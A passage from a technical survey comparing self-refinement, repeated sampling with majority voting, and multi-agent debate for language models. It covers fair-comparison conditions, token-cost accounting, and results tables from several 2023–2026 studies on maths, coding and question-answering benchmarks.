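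*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined automatically designed teams by comparing them with self-consistency. The teams consistently scored lower, despite costing up to ten times as much. Self-consistency is a sensible baseline when answers are easy to compare, because it was stronger than self-refinement on average in both ADAS and AFlow. Self-refinement is a more useful baseline for tasks such as essays, where a program cannot easily take a vote, and for teams that mainly review and revise.

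### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison gives both methods the same first prompt. If the team's first prompt contains clearer instructions, any gain from the wording is counted as a gain from using a team. The bias can also favour self-refinement, as it did in Prajapati and Mohite's comparison, where self-refinement's first prompt was better than the direct prompt. Starting both methods from the same saved drafts avoids this bias, but only works if the team begins with complete drafts.

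A fair comparison also requires similar tuning on both sides. AFlow's search used wrong predictions and the expected answers on validation questions to rewrite its prompts, but a fixed method such as Self-Refine gets no such tuning. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) sets out a fairer plan for testing a system that works out how value-added tax applies to a case. The plan is to tune the single agent on separate development cases and adjust its token use to within 10% of the team's.

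Both sides should have **the same model, tools and information**, because an advantage in any of these favours the side that has it. An experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows this for information. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B each received four shared clues and two of six further clues. Debate scored 18.2% and a vote without messages scored 7.7%, while a single call that received all the clues scored 92.5%. When a team divides up the evidence, at least one baseline should receive all of it.

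**Stated rounds and a stopping rule.** Self-refinement may have no chance to fix a long answer if it gets too few rounds, and may break correct answers if it gets too many. Both mistakes favour the team. Choosing the number of rounds after seeing the test results favours whichever method was adjusted, and choosing the best of several team designs in the same way favours the team. The VAT study therefore names one team design for its main comparison before looking at the results, and treats a comparison with the best-scoring design as a secondary check.

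A fair comparison gives neither self-refinement nor the team access to correct answers. If self-refinement stops when its answer matches the answer key, it can never change a correct answer to a wrong one, and the team looks worse than it should. If only the team can see a test from the benchmark, as on MBPP in AFlow, the team looks better than it should.

A team and its baseline often can't be matched exactly on resources, but which one used more determines what the comparison can show. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes that a team can be said to do better only if the baseline used at least as many resources, and that a gain can be ruled out if a baseline with no more resources scored as well. In AFlow's HumanEval results, debate scored 1.5 points higher than Self-Refine but cost almost twice as much, so the rule does not support crediting debate with the gain. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied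 the rule to 516 team configurations from nine studies, 109 could not be decided.

The report should give the number of tokens each method used as well as the limit. *The Cost of Consensus* gave a single agent ten times the usual output budget, but every model stopped before using it up. Tran and Kiela matched the requested thinking budgets because they considered the model provider's token counts unreliable. Matching requested budgets can still leave a large difference in the amount of visible text. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a requested budget of 100 thinking tokens, the single agent wrote 138 visible words on average and scored 33.3%, while their "sequential" method wrote 527 and scored 46.2%. With a budget of 1,000, the single agent scored 55.1% and the sequential method scored 50.7%.

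Both methods should answer the same questions, and a paired analysis should count the questions where their results differ. Suppose self-refinement gets 400 of 500 questions right and a team gets 415. Treated as separate samples, the three-point difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points and could easily be luck. But suppose only the team was right on 25 questions and only self-refinement was right on 10. The paired standard error is then about 1.2 points, which makes chance a much less likely explanation. Separate error margins for each method, like those in ADAS, don't show how often the methods differ on the same question, so they can hide a real difference.

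## Self-refinement against repeated sampling at equal cost

On maths questions with small models, voting over independent samples has beaten Self-Refine when both methods generate the same number of tokens. The evidence is more mixed for larger models, programming tasks that come with tests, and token limits too low for a sample to reach an answer.

### Measuring the cost

Suppose a question, a draft and a critique are each 300 tokens long. A draft and one round of self-refinement take three calls, which together read 1,800 tokens and write 900. An independent sample reads 300 tokens and writes 300. The number of samples that fit the same budget depends on how cost is measured. In the last three rows, an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

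| Cost measure | Samples for the cost of one round |
|---|---|
| Calls | 3 |
| Output tokens | 3 |
| Input and output tokens | 4.5 |
| Price, paying for all input | 3.5 |
| Price, paying for the question only once when sampling | 4 |
| Price, paying nothing for repeated input in either method | 3 |

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, treat calls, total tokens and price as three separate budgets. They point out that a program can request several outputs from one prompt and pay for that prompt once, which makes repeated sampling cheaper. Caching can also make self-refinement cheaper, because many providers store the processed form of a recent prompt and charge less for a later prompt that begins with the same text. The saving is largest when each prompt in the loop repeats the conversation so far and adds to the end, and smaller when the critic gets a new prompt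 with a different beginning.

Matching the two methods by number of calls penalises loops with short critiques, because a one-line verdict counts as much as a full solution. In Mirzaei's *Sample More, Reflect Less*, for example, a three-round Self-Refine run on GSM8K made seven calls but generated about as many tokens as five samples from the same 7B model. Matching on calls would have given the vote two extra samples. Matching on output tokens avoids this problem but favours self-refinement, because it leaves out the compute used for rereading.

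Repeated sampling has its largest advantage in latency. Each self-refinement step has to wait for the one before it, while a program with enough hardware can draw 16 samples in parallel in about the time it takes to draw one.

### The 2024 comparison

Wang and colleagues compared seven ways of prompting models, including debate and Reflexion, on budgets of up to 20 calls or 10,000 input and output tokens per question. Within its budget, self-consistency drew 20 samples, while Reflexion made up to ten attempts with nine reflections between them. On maths, commonsense and fact-finding questions, self-consistency usually did better than the more elaborate methods, and on HotPotQA it did about as well as debate and Reflexion. Reflexion did worst of those three.

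Self-Refine was not among the seven methods, but a similar one, progressive-hint prompting, was. It puts the model's earlier answers into the next prompt as hints. Wang and colleagues found it less effective than self-consistency and two methods that plan or split up the problem first. The main exception to the general pattern was Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes and evaluates partial solutions. With GPT-4 it clearly beat sampling on the Game of 24, though only on a large budget. With GPT-3.5 it lost by a wide margin, so the method evidently needs a model that can judge its own partial solutions.

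Small differences in this study could be due to chance. Mirzaei set out to repeat the comparison with better statistics, pointing out that the study used 100 questions per dataset and reported no error margins.

### Self-Refine on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. Self-Refine ran for three rounds at temperature zero. For the baseline, each model wrote 16 solutions to every question at temperature 0.7. Mirzaei then repeatedly drew groups of 1 to 16 solutions and took a vote within each group to plot accuracy against output tokens.

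The curve makes it possible to compare each method with the vote at the number of tokens that method actually used. On MATH-500, Self-Refine with the 7B model generated 2,627 tokens per question on average and a single sample took 536, so Self-Refine used as many tokens as 4.9 samples. Mirzaei estimated the vote's accuracy at 4.9 samples from the results for four and six.

| Model and benchmark | One greedy answer | Self-Refine | Vote at equal output | Difference (95% interval) |
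|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | −6.3 (−11.5 to −1.2) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | −6.3 (−11.8 to −0.8) |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | −4.7 (−8.5 to −1.3) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | −5.1 (−10.5 to +0.1) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |

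Self-Refine trailed the vote in all six settings. The intervals come from paired comparisons on the same questions. Testing several methods at once raises the chance that one will look worse by luck, so Mirzaei also corrected for the number of methods in each setting. After this correction, the deficits remained significant for the 3B and 7B models on GSM8K and for the 7B model on MATH-500. None remains significant after a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons in the study.

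Mirzaei concludes that tokens used to reconsider an answer would be better used for another attempt. The table supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show that criticism did much damage. In five of the six settings, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as one greedy answer, and in the other it got four fewer questions right. The refinement rounds either changed very little or fixed as many answers as they broke. Nearly all of Self-Refine's deficit therefore comes from how much voting over repeated samples improved on the greedy answer.

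A different critique prompt might have changed more answers, for better or worse. Mirzaei asked the model to point out any errors and to be "specific and brief", and included none of the worked examples that Madaan and colleagues used.

Part of the vote's advantage on MATH-500 also comes from a limit of 1,024 tokens per call, which cut some long solutions short. A vote can still succeed if a few of its samples finish, but a single answer that doesn't finish counts as wrong. On the 109 MATH-500 questions for which every method and every sample from the 7B model gave a readable answer, Self-Refine trailed the vote by 4.5 points instead of 6.3, and the difference was no longer significant. These are the easier questions, so neither figure is clearly the better estimate.

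### Choosing an answer or counting votes

In another part of the study, Mirzaei tested the model's judgement directly. The model wrote eight solutions to a question, then read all eight and picked the one it judged most likely to be correct, a form of best-of-*N* selection. Mirzaei also took a simple vote over the same eight solutions, so the two methods differ only in how the final answer is chosen.

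| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Vote | Picks that differed from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 30 of 150 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 55 of 150 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 17 of 150 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 48 of 150 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 8 of 150 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 24 of 150 |

The vote was significantly better with the two smaller models. With the 7B model, the difference could be due to chance. The smallest model picked the first solution about three quarters of the time, which is nearly the same as picking at random, so its picks were only one to three points better than a single sample.

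The gap closes mostly because larger models agree with the vote more often, rather than because they judge better. When the model and the vote disagreed and exactly one of them was right, the 7B model was right in only 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. To beat the vote, it would have to be right in more than half of those cases. Training may achieve this. Mirzaei cites *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025), in which a model of about this size beat a majority vote after being trained to check its own solutions.

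Judging also takes more compute than the output token count reflects, because the model has to reread eight solutions. When Mirzaei included input tokens, best-of-*N*'s deficit against a vote using equal compute on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points for the 3B model. Mirzaei did not record input tokens for Self-Refine, but that method also rereads its drafts and critiques, so counting them would presumably widen its deficit too.

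### A Reflexion loop that never started

Mirzaei's version of Reflexion asked the model whether its answer was correct and tried again only if it said no. The 1.5B model answered yes for all 300 of its answers, although about a quarter were wrong on GSM8K and more than half on MATH-500, so the reflection step never ran. Reflexion still looked like one of the better methods because it scored 3.9 points above the vote at equal cost on GSM8K. At that cost, however, the vote consisted of a single sample, and the difference was well within chance.

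The 3B model stopped immediately on 77% of the GSM8K questions and 31% of the MATH-500 questions, so changing the model effectively changed the method, even though the code was the same. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, so for any loop that decides when to stop, readers also need to know how often it ran.

When Mirzaei forced three retries on every question, the models did start reflecting, but their accuracy was 4.2 to 10.1 points lower than that of a vote over repeated samples at equal cost. On MATH-500, all three models also scored lower than they did with a single greedy answer. Each reflection prompt told the model that its answer might be wrong, which probably encouraged it to abandon some correct answers.

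### A theory of reading and thinking under a token limit

Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation of why rereading a draft can be a disadvantage even when the draft does not mislead the model. If the context window holds *W* tokens, and the question, draft and instructions take up *q*, *m* and *c* tokens, the model has *g* = *W* − *q* − *m* − *c* tokens left for reasoning. Drawing an independent sample leaves *m* more tokens for reasoning, because there is no draft to read.

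To find out what those tokens are worth, the researchers limited single answers to between 64 and 4,096 tokens and measured accuracy at each limit. Accuracy was near zero when the limit was too short for a solution, rose steeply, then levelled off. They fitted this curve:

accuracy = *p* × *g*ᵏ / (*g*ᵏ + *g*₀ᵏ)

Here *p* is the accuracy with unlimited tokens, *g*₀ is the number of tokens at which the model reaches half of that accuracy, and *k* sets how steeply accuracy rises. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, *g*₀ was 256 tokens, close to the model's median solution length of 264 tokens.

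In an invented example, the question has 150 tokens, the draft has 300 and the instructions have 50, with *p* = 0.9, *g*₀ = 400 and *k* = 3.

| Window | Room with a draft to reread | Accuracy | Room without a draft | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 500 | 0.60 | 800 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1,500 | 0.88 | 1,800 | 0.89 |

The draft can still be worth including if reading it raises *p* enough, for instance by giving the model a good idea to build on. With a window of 2,000 tokens, *p* would only have to rise from 0.90 to 0.91. With 1,000 tokens, *p* would have to rise to 1.21, which is impossible because accuracy can't exceed 1.

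Unlike self-refinement, repeated sampling also gains from voting. The gain is limited because samples from one model tend to contain the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then *n* votes are equivalent to *n*/(1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)) independent ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, *ρ* was about 0.35 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MATH-500, so five votes were equivalent to about 2.1 and 1.3 independent votes. If half of all wrong answers are identical, extra votes make the result worse when the model is right less than a third of the time.

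The theory does not give the methods equal total budgets. *W* limits each call, so a draft and two revisions can fill three windows, while five samples can fill five. The theory most directly describes a model with a small context window or a strict limit on each call.

Nguyen and colleagues then measured self-refinement with five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on four benchmarks, with windows of 1,200 to 6,500 tokens and up to two revisions. These are the results on MATH-500:

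| Model | *g*₀ (tokens) | First draft | Largest gain from revising | Loss after two revisions, smallest window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 433 | 64.7% | 1.3 points | 44.3 points |
| Falcon3-7B | 475 | 55.1% | 3.5 points | 31.3 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 459 | 65.7% | 2.3 points | 27.1 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 226 | 38.2% | 3.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 222 | 33.7% | 0 points | 15.3 points |

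As the theory implies, the three models that need the most room for a solution lost the most in the smallest window. But the size of the loss doesn't fit the formula. Given the paper's average lengths for MATH-500, a window of 1,200 tokens leaves 670 for the revision. At that length, Qwen2.5-7B's curve gives an accuracy of about 56%, but the measured accuracy was about 20%. This may be because a revision that runs out of tokens replaces a complete draft, and the next revision then starts from the unfinished text.

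Revision could help slightly in larger windows. The largest gain for each of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark averaged 1.7 points, even though the researchers picked the best window and number of revisions after seeing the results. Falcon3-7B gained the most, 6.7 points on MMLU-Pro. In 14 of the 20 combinations, the unrevised draft was best in more windows than either one or two revisions.

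### Why successive answers explore less

Sampling also does better when models have plenty of tokens, so a token limit can't be the whole explanation. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open reasoning models up to eight attempts at each problem. In parallel sampling the attempts were independent, and in sequential sampling the model saw either its previous attempt or all of its earlier ones. Parallel sampling did better on AIME 2025 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems. On AIME, telling the model to answer again worked better than telling it to find problems and improve its answer.

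The researchers tested three possible reasons:

- **The vote.** Parallel sampling ended with a vote on AIME and sequential sampling returned its last answer. Giving the sequential attempts a vote too did not raise their accuracy. Even with a perfect judge to pick the best attempt, the parallel attempts were ahead, so they must have included a correct answer more often.
- **The longer prompt.** Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a programming problem did not lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy, which was 62.2% without the code and 63.2% with it.
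- **Less exploration.** Sequential attempts were more alike than parallel ones for every model tested. The models also thought for much less time once they could see an earlier solution.

For example, on an AIME problem whose correct answer was 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 in its seventh attempt, then repeated the argument almost word for word in its eighth. Feedback from tests did not always prevent such repetition. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts at one problem, although it kept failing the same test.

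Gu and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of solutions, not tokens. The models generated less reasoning in later rounds, so sequential sampling probably used fewer output tokens, and a comparison at equal token counts might have been closer.

In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) ran Self-Refine for 60 answers per question with three open models, on olympiad maths and reasoning games. Depending on the model and benchmark, 27% to 71% of the runs had entered an attractor by the fourth answer. An attractor is their term for a set of answers that a loop rarely leaves.

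Getting stuck is harmless if the answer is correct. To estimate how often it is harmful, the researchers ran Self-Refine and two other sequential methods and looked at pairs of runs on the same question that both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of pairs, only one run ended with a correct answer. From this they calculate that escaping attractors with wrong answers could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points.

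Their remedy is to switch between two models during the run, since one model may leave an answer that the other keeps repeating. This lowered the share of runs that entered an attractor early by 21.2 percentage points on average. It also solved 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than parallel sampling with equal compute. That figure counts a problem as solved if any answer during the run was correct, so a user would still need a way to recognise the correct one. Because a loop that switches models is no longer self-refinement by a single model, its gain is better evidence for mixed teams.

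### Results that favour refinement

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report the opposite result. They compared three, six or nine successive attempts with the same number of independent ones, using five open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and graduate-level science questions. Successive attempts scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest lead was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

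The two methods had the same token limits but did not necessarily use the same number of tokens. Each attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a hard competition problem. A successive attempt can continue from an unfinished solution, while an independent one has to start again within the same limit. This would explain why successive attempts led by an average of about 19 points on the AIME problems but only 4.5 on the science questions. The limits also don't count the compute used to reread earlier attempts.

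Some of the smaller leads are uncertain for other reasons. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the paper's tables give inconsistent scores for the two GPT-OSS models. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024, the main table lists 66.7% for six successive attempts, 10 points ahead of independent ones. The table comparing voting methods lists a best score of 56.7% for the same six attempts, which would be a tie. The successive method also took a vote over all its attempts, so it combined refinement with self-consistency.

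In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Sharma and Chopra made Qwen3-30B use its full budget, from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per science question. Successive attempts beat repeated sampling by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget. Nguyen and colleagues' curve suggests how splitting a fixed budget can cause this. With the values from the invented example, one attempt with 1,200 tokens for reasoning would be right 87% of the time, while each of three attempts with 400 tokens would be right 45% of the time. A vote over the three answers could not make up the difference. Sampling therefore needs a budget large enough for several complete solutions.

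Training can also change which method does better. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports results for a model trained with reinforcement learning on competitive programming. A single answer took about 60,000 tokens and was right 34% of the time. With 160,000 tokens, sequential refinement reached about 49% and parallel generation about 45%. Refinement scored higher at every budget but took longer to run, and combining the two gave the best results.

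A single revision can also be worth the tokens it uses. In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) tested agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash that alternate between thinking, using a tool and reading the result. In the revision method, the model reviewed a finished run and could rewrite the answer, but could not use any more tools. The token counts include input tokens.

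| Method | GSM8K | HotPotQA | FEVER (checking claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 75.7% (3,720 tokens) | 38.3% (9,162) | 62.2% (3,508) |
| One run and a revision | 85.9% (4,752) | 39.2% (12,399) | 63.7% (5,996) |
| Vote over three runs | 79.2% (11,434) | 44.4% (27,846) | 63.3% (10,752) |
| Three runs combined by the model | 87.7% (13,945) | 42.8% (35,398) | 66.7% (15,037) |

On GSM8K, one revision beat the vote by 6.7 points with less than half the tokens. The low starting score suggests that the revision was fixing something other than mathematical errors, since GPT-4 already scored above 90% on this benchmark in 2023. The tool-using format may have led the agent to wrong or unfinished answers that the model could easily correct when it read the whole run. Combining three runs also worked well, which fits this explanation because it too ended with a new call that read the finished work.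 On the other two benchmarks, revision added less than two points, and without tools it could not look up missing facts.

Simhadri also tested Reflexion, which gained 7.7 points on HotPotQA and 16.2 on FEVER. But the program stopped retrying as soon as the answer matched the key, so those gains would be smaller in real use.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) compared repairing programs with sampling new ones on an equal budget. The gains from repair were often modest and sometimes absent, even though code that comes with tests should suit refinement better than maths, since a failed test shows the model that its draft is wrong. Repair was more effective with better feedback from a stronger model or a person, which suggests that the models' own explanations of the failures limited repair.

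Tests also help sampling, because a program can run them on every sample and return one that passes. Gu and colleagues did this on LiveCodeBench, adding tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Parallel sampling still beat a loop that received the error messages from the public tests. The loop had to stop once a program passed those tests, even if it would fail the hidden tests.

### Essays, designs and other tasks without a vote

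A program can't take a simple vote on essays, because two good ones may not share a sentence. Designs have the same problem, since two floor plans can be good for different reasons, and taking the most common choice for each room could produce a building whose rooms don't fit together.

Some tasks fall between these cases. Simhadri's HotPotQA answers could be worded differently but mean the same thing, so a model first grouped them by meaning and the program then took the largest group. Programs that look different can be compared by running them on the same inputs. A model could group essay drafts by their main conclusion, but the vote would then choose the most common conclusion, not the best-written essay.

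For open-ended work, the practical alternatives are to pick one sample at random, have a model or person choose the best, or have a model combine several. Mirzaei points out that these are weaker than a majority vote, so self-criticism may well beat them on the tasks it was designed for. In a test by Madaan and colleagues, people preferred one refined output to four separate ones, which is evidence for this, although the refined output could take considerably more tokens.

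Sampling does have one advantage on creative tasks. When Sharma and Chopra had GPT-OSS-120B write jokes, independent attempts covered a wider range of subjects than successive attempts, although the successive attempts used a more varied vocabulary. They did not measure whether either set was funnier. Sampling is a good choice for someone who wants many different ideas, and they can still refine the best one afterwards.

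## Comparisons with multi-agent debate

A model that overlooks an error while writing a draft often overlooks it again while checking. In a debate, other agents also read the draft, and they may catch the error if they solved the problem differently. Early experiments found large gains from debate. Several later ones found that agents do as well or better when they revise alone or vote without debating, but a 2026 study of a larger model found a small advantage for debate.

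### What a second reader might add

Debate beat single-agent reflection on all six tasks that Du and colleagues tested in 2023. On naming a legal chess move, for example, a single agent scored 29.3% without reflection and 38.8% with it, while debate scored 45.2%.

Unlike a vote, a debate can produce an answer that no agent gave at first. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When the download is 40% complete, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download over. ChatGPT added 40 minutes before the restart, 20 for the restart and 60 for the remaining 120 GB, and answered 120. Bard's answer, 100, was also wrong, but its solution included the 100 minutes needed to download the whole file. After receiving that solution, ChatGPT replaced its 60 minutes with 100 and reached the correct total, 160.

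ChatGPT might also have found the mistake by rereading its own solution, and the example doesn't control for that. The example does show how one agent's wrong answer can contain the step that another agent needs.

Du and colleagues also noticed that their agents were "agreeable" and nearly always settled on a single answer, which was sometimes wrong. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. When all the agents gave the same first answer, they rarely changed it, so a debate among copies of one model is unlikely to correct a mistake that they all make.

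### Ten agents debating or revising alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with the same number of agents revising their answers alone. Each team consisted of ten copies of one model, which was Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger, less typical ones, and from MMLU-Hard, a selection of MMLU questions on physics, maths, logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard questions. Every other combination of model and benchmark used 100 questions, and the researchers ran each combination three times.

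Each agent answered three times. The paper counts this as three rounds, but only two of them are rounds of revision. The agents revised under one of three conditions:

- **Debate:** the agent saw its own previous answer and the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the other nine.
- **Unrelated text:** the agent saw its own previous answer and reasoning that agents had written for different questions.
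- **Revising alone:** the agent saw only its own previous answer.

In all three conditions, the ten agents then chose the final answer by vote. The paper calls the last condition "self-correction", but it differs from a single self-refinement loop because ten agents revise separately and then vote, with no separate critique call.

In the single-pass baseline, one agent answers once, without revision or voting. In another single-call test, the researchers gave one agent ten times the usual output limit and told it to work carefully and verify its answer.

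| Model and benchmark | One short answer | One long answer | Ten revising alone | Ten with unrelated text | Ten debating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 43.5% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 18.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 40.0% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
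| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 70.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 46.7% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

On GSM-Hard, Qwen scored 33 points higher with debate than with one short answer, but ten agents revising alone gained 35 points, so messages from other agents can't explain the improvement. Debate scored below solitary revision in all six rows. Llama's deficits could be due to chance, and Ministral's deficit on MMLU-Hard is only ten answers out of 300, but the other three are harder to dismiss. Qwen agents on GSM-Hard even did better after reading reasoning about unrelated questions than about the question they were answering.

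The short answer is also a weak baseline because its prompt limited the agent to four lines. The revision prompt did not repeat that limit, so part of the gain from revising may come from more room to reason. The long answers support this explanation in four of the six rows, where one agent giving a long answer beat ten agents revising alone or scored within a point of them. The two exceptions are both on GSM-Hard, where Qwen's long answers trailed solitary revision by 17.5 points and Ministral's by 29.6.

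The methods also differ greatly in cost. These are the tokens per problem, counting input and output:

| Model and benchmark | One long answer | Ten revising alone | Ten debating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 630 | 5,396 | 18,240 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 1,543 | 10,707 | 23,816 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 1,109 | 5,335 | 17,809 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 619 | 6,170 | 17,401 |
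| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 1,536 | 12,831 | 28,631 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 1,408 | 7,009 | 18,723 |

Debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-refinement, mostly because every agent had to read the output of nine others. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, the output was nearly the same length (2,428 tokens against 2,336), but debate's input was five times larger.

The token figures for teams probably cover only the last of the three rounds. In a later test with a reasoning model, one answer to an MMLU-Hard question took 1,473 tokens, so ten first answers would take about 14,700. The paper lists only 13,200 for the ten agents revising alone. If the main figures have the same problem, both kinds of team use considerably more tokens than the table shows, and the single long answer is even more efficient by comparison.

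### How the debates went wrong

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways in which debate failed: conformity, fragility and a failure of the final vote.

Conformity means adopting the team's most common answer instead of judging the reasoning. The paper reports rates of up to 85.5%, but these evidently include agents that already held the common answer. Agents can also agree without influencing each other. When ten copies of Qwen revised alone on GSM-Hard, 73.0% ended on the team's most common answer, compared with a "conformity" rate of 73.4% in the debate.

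The rise in agreement is better evidence. Debate increased it from 73.0% to 83.5% for Qwen on GSM-Hard and from 46.5% to 67.6% for Llama, but neither team became more accurate than the same model working alone. The agents' stated confidence gave them little help in deciding which agent to believe, because between 78.5% and 95.6% of the scores before the debate, depending on the model, were 100 out of 100.

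On GSM-Hard, Ministral was easily disrupted by added text rather than inclined to conform to its peers. Agents that read their peers' reasoning changed 70.0% of their correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 10.7% of their wrong answers. If those rates stayed constant, accuracy would settle at about 13%, and individual agents did end at 14.4%. Voting accuracy fell from 27.7% on the first answers to 20.7% after the debate. Agents shown unrelated text also did much worse than agents revising alone, so the extra material in the prompt seems to have harmed this model whether or not it was relevant.

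A tight output limit can cause a similar collapse. In an early version of the MMLU-Hard test, agents could write only 350 tokens. In the last round of debate, 82.2% of Ministral's answers were unreadable, often because the agent ran out of tokens before stating its choice. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens increased the debate's accuracy from 40.7% to 62.0%.

The last failure occurs when at least one agent has the correct answer but the team votes for a different one. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one agent was right on 53.0% of questions and the team on 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. This gap does not by itself show that debate is harmful. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger when agents revised alone than when they debated (41.7 points compared with 24.3 for Llama), and with ten agents choosing among four options, at least one will often be right by luck.

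Ministral's agents solved 100 of the 300 GSM-Hard questions alone but not in a debate. In 56 of these cases, the debate ended in a wrong answer even though most of the agents had been right before it began.

Debate still scored below solitary revision when each Qwen agent read two peers instead of nine, with accuracy of 59.7% on GSM-Hard and 60.7% on MMLU-Hard. At a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.4, Qwen's solitary score on MMLU-Hard fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, while debate scored 61.7%. The six-point advantage of revising alone on MMLU-Hard therefore depended on the temperature.

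Preliminary tests with other models gave mixed results. On GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6% with debate and 63.0% with solitary revision, so debate's disadvantage isn't limited to the smallest models. With Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, debate scored 90.0% on MMLU-Hard and solitary revision 87.0%, but debate trailed by 1.6 points on GSM-Hard. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard with debate and 50.0% with solitary revision. Debate did worse than solitary revision in the other three tests of mixed teams. The mixed-team tests used 100 questions and a single run, so they are more useful for suggesting experiments than for drawing firm conclusions.

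### A theory in which debate leaves beliefs unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation of why a vote might account for most of the gain. In their model, each agent's weights for the possible answers behave like balls in an urn, with one colour per answer. To answer a question, the agent draws a ball at random. It then reads the team's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each.

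Suppose five agents each start with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answers are right, so each agent adds three right balls and two wrong ones, and its chance stays at nine out of 15, or 60%. If all five answers happen to be right, the chance rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%, and if only one is right, it falls to 7 out of 15, or 47%. Over all possible outcomes, these gains and losses cancel out on average.

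In general, if an agent has *S* balls, a share *p* of which are right, and reads *n* answers from agents with the same share, its expected share after the round is

(*Sp* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*

A process like this is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its current one. Debate can change what a particular team believes, but it doesn't make the agents more accurate on average.

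Voting improves accuracy. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. Under the same model, a vote after one round of debate would be right slightly less often, 67.5% of the time, because the agents have all read the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Agents in this model count answers but ignore the reasons for them, so a correct proof has no more influence than a guess. The model also assumes that the agents are identical and that they all read one another's answers. Choi and colleagues show that the result also holds for an agent that rereads only its own answers, which they equate with self-refinement. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer self-refinement to debate. Real models can do better than it predicts if they recognise good arguments,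 or worse if reading other answers confuses them.

The voting part also requires the right answer to be the most likely one. Its general guarantees are very loose for small teams. For five agents that are each right 60% of the time, the guaranteed probability of a correct majority is only 9.5%, while the actual probability is 68.3%.

Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven benchmarks. These are the average scores, with two rounds of revision in the debate:

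| Model | One answer | Vote over five answers | Debate, 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% |

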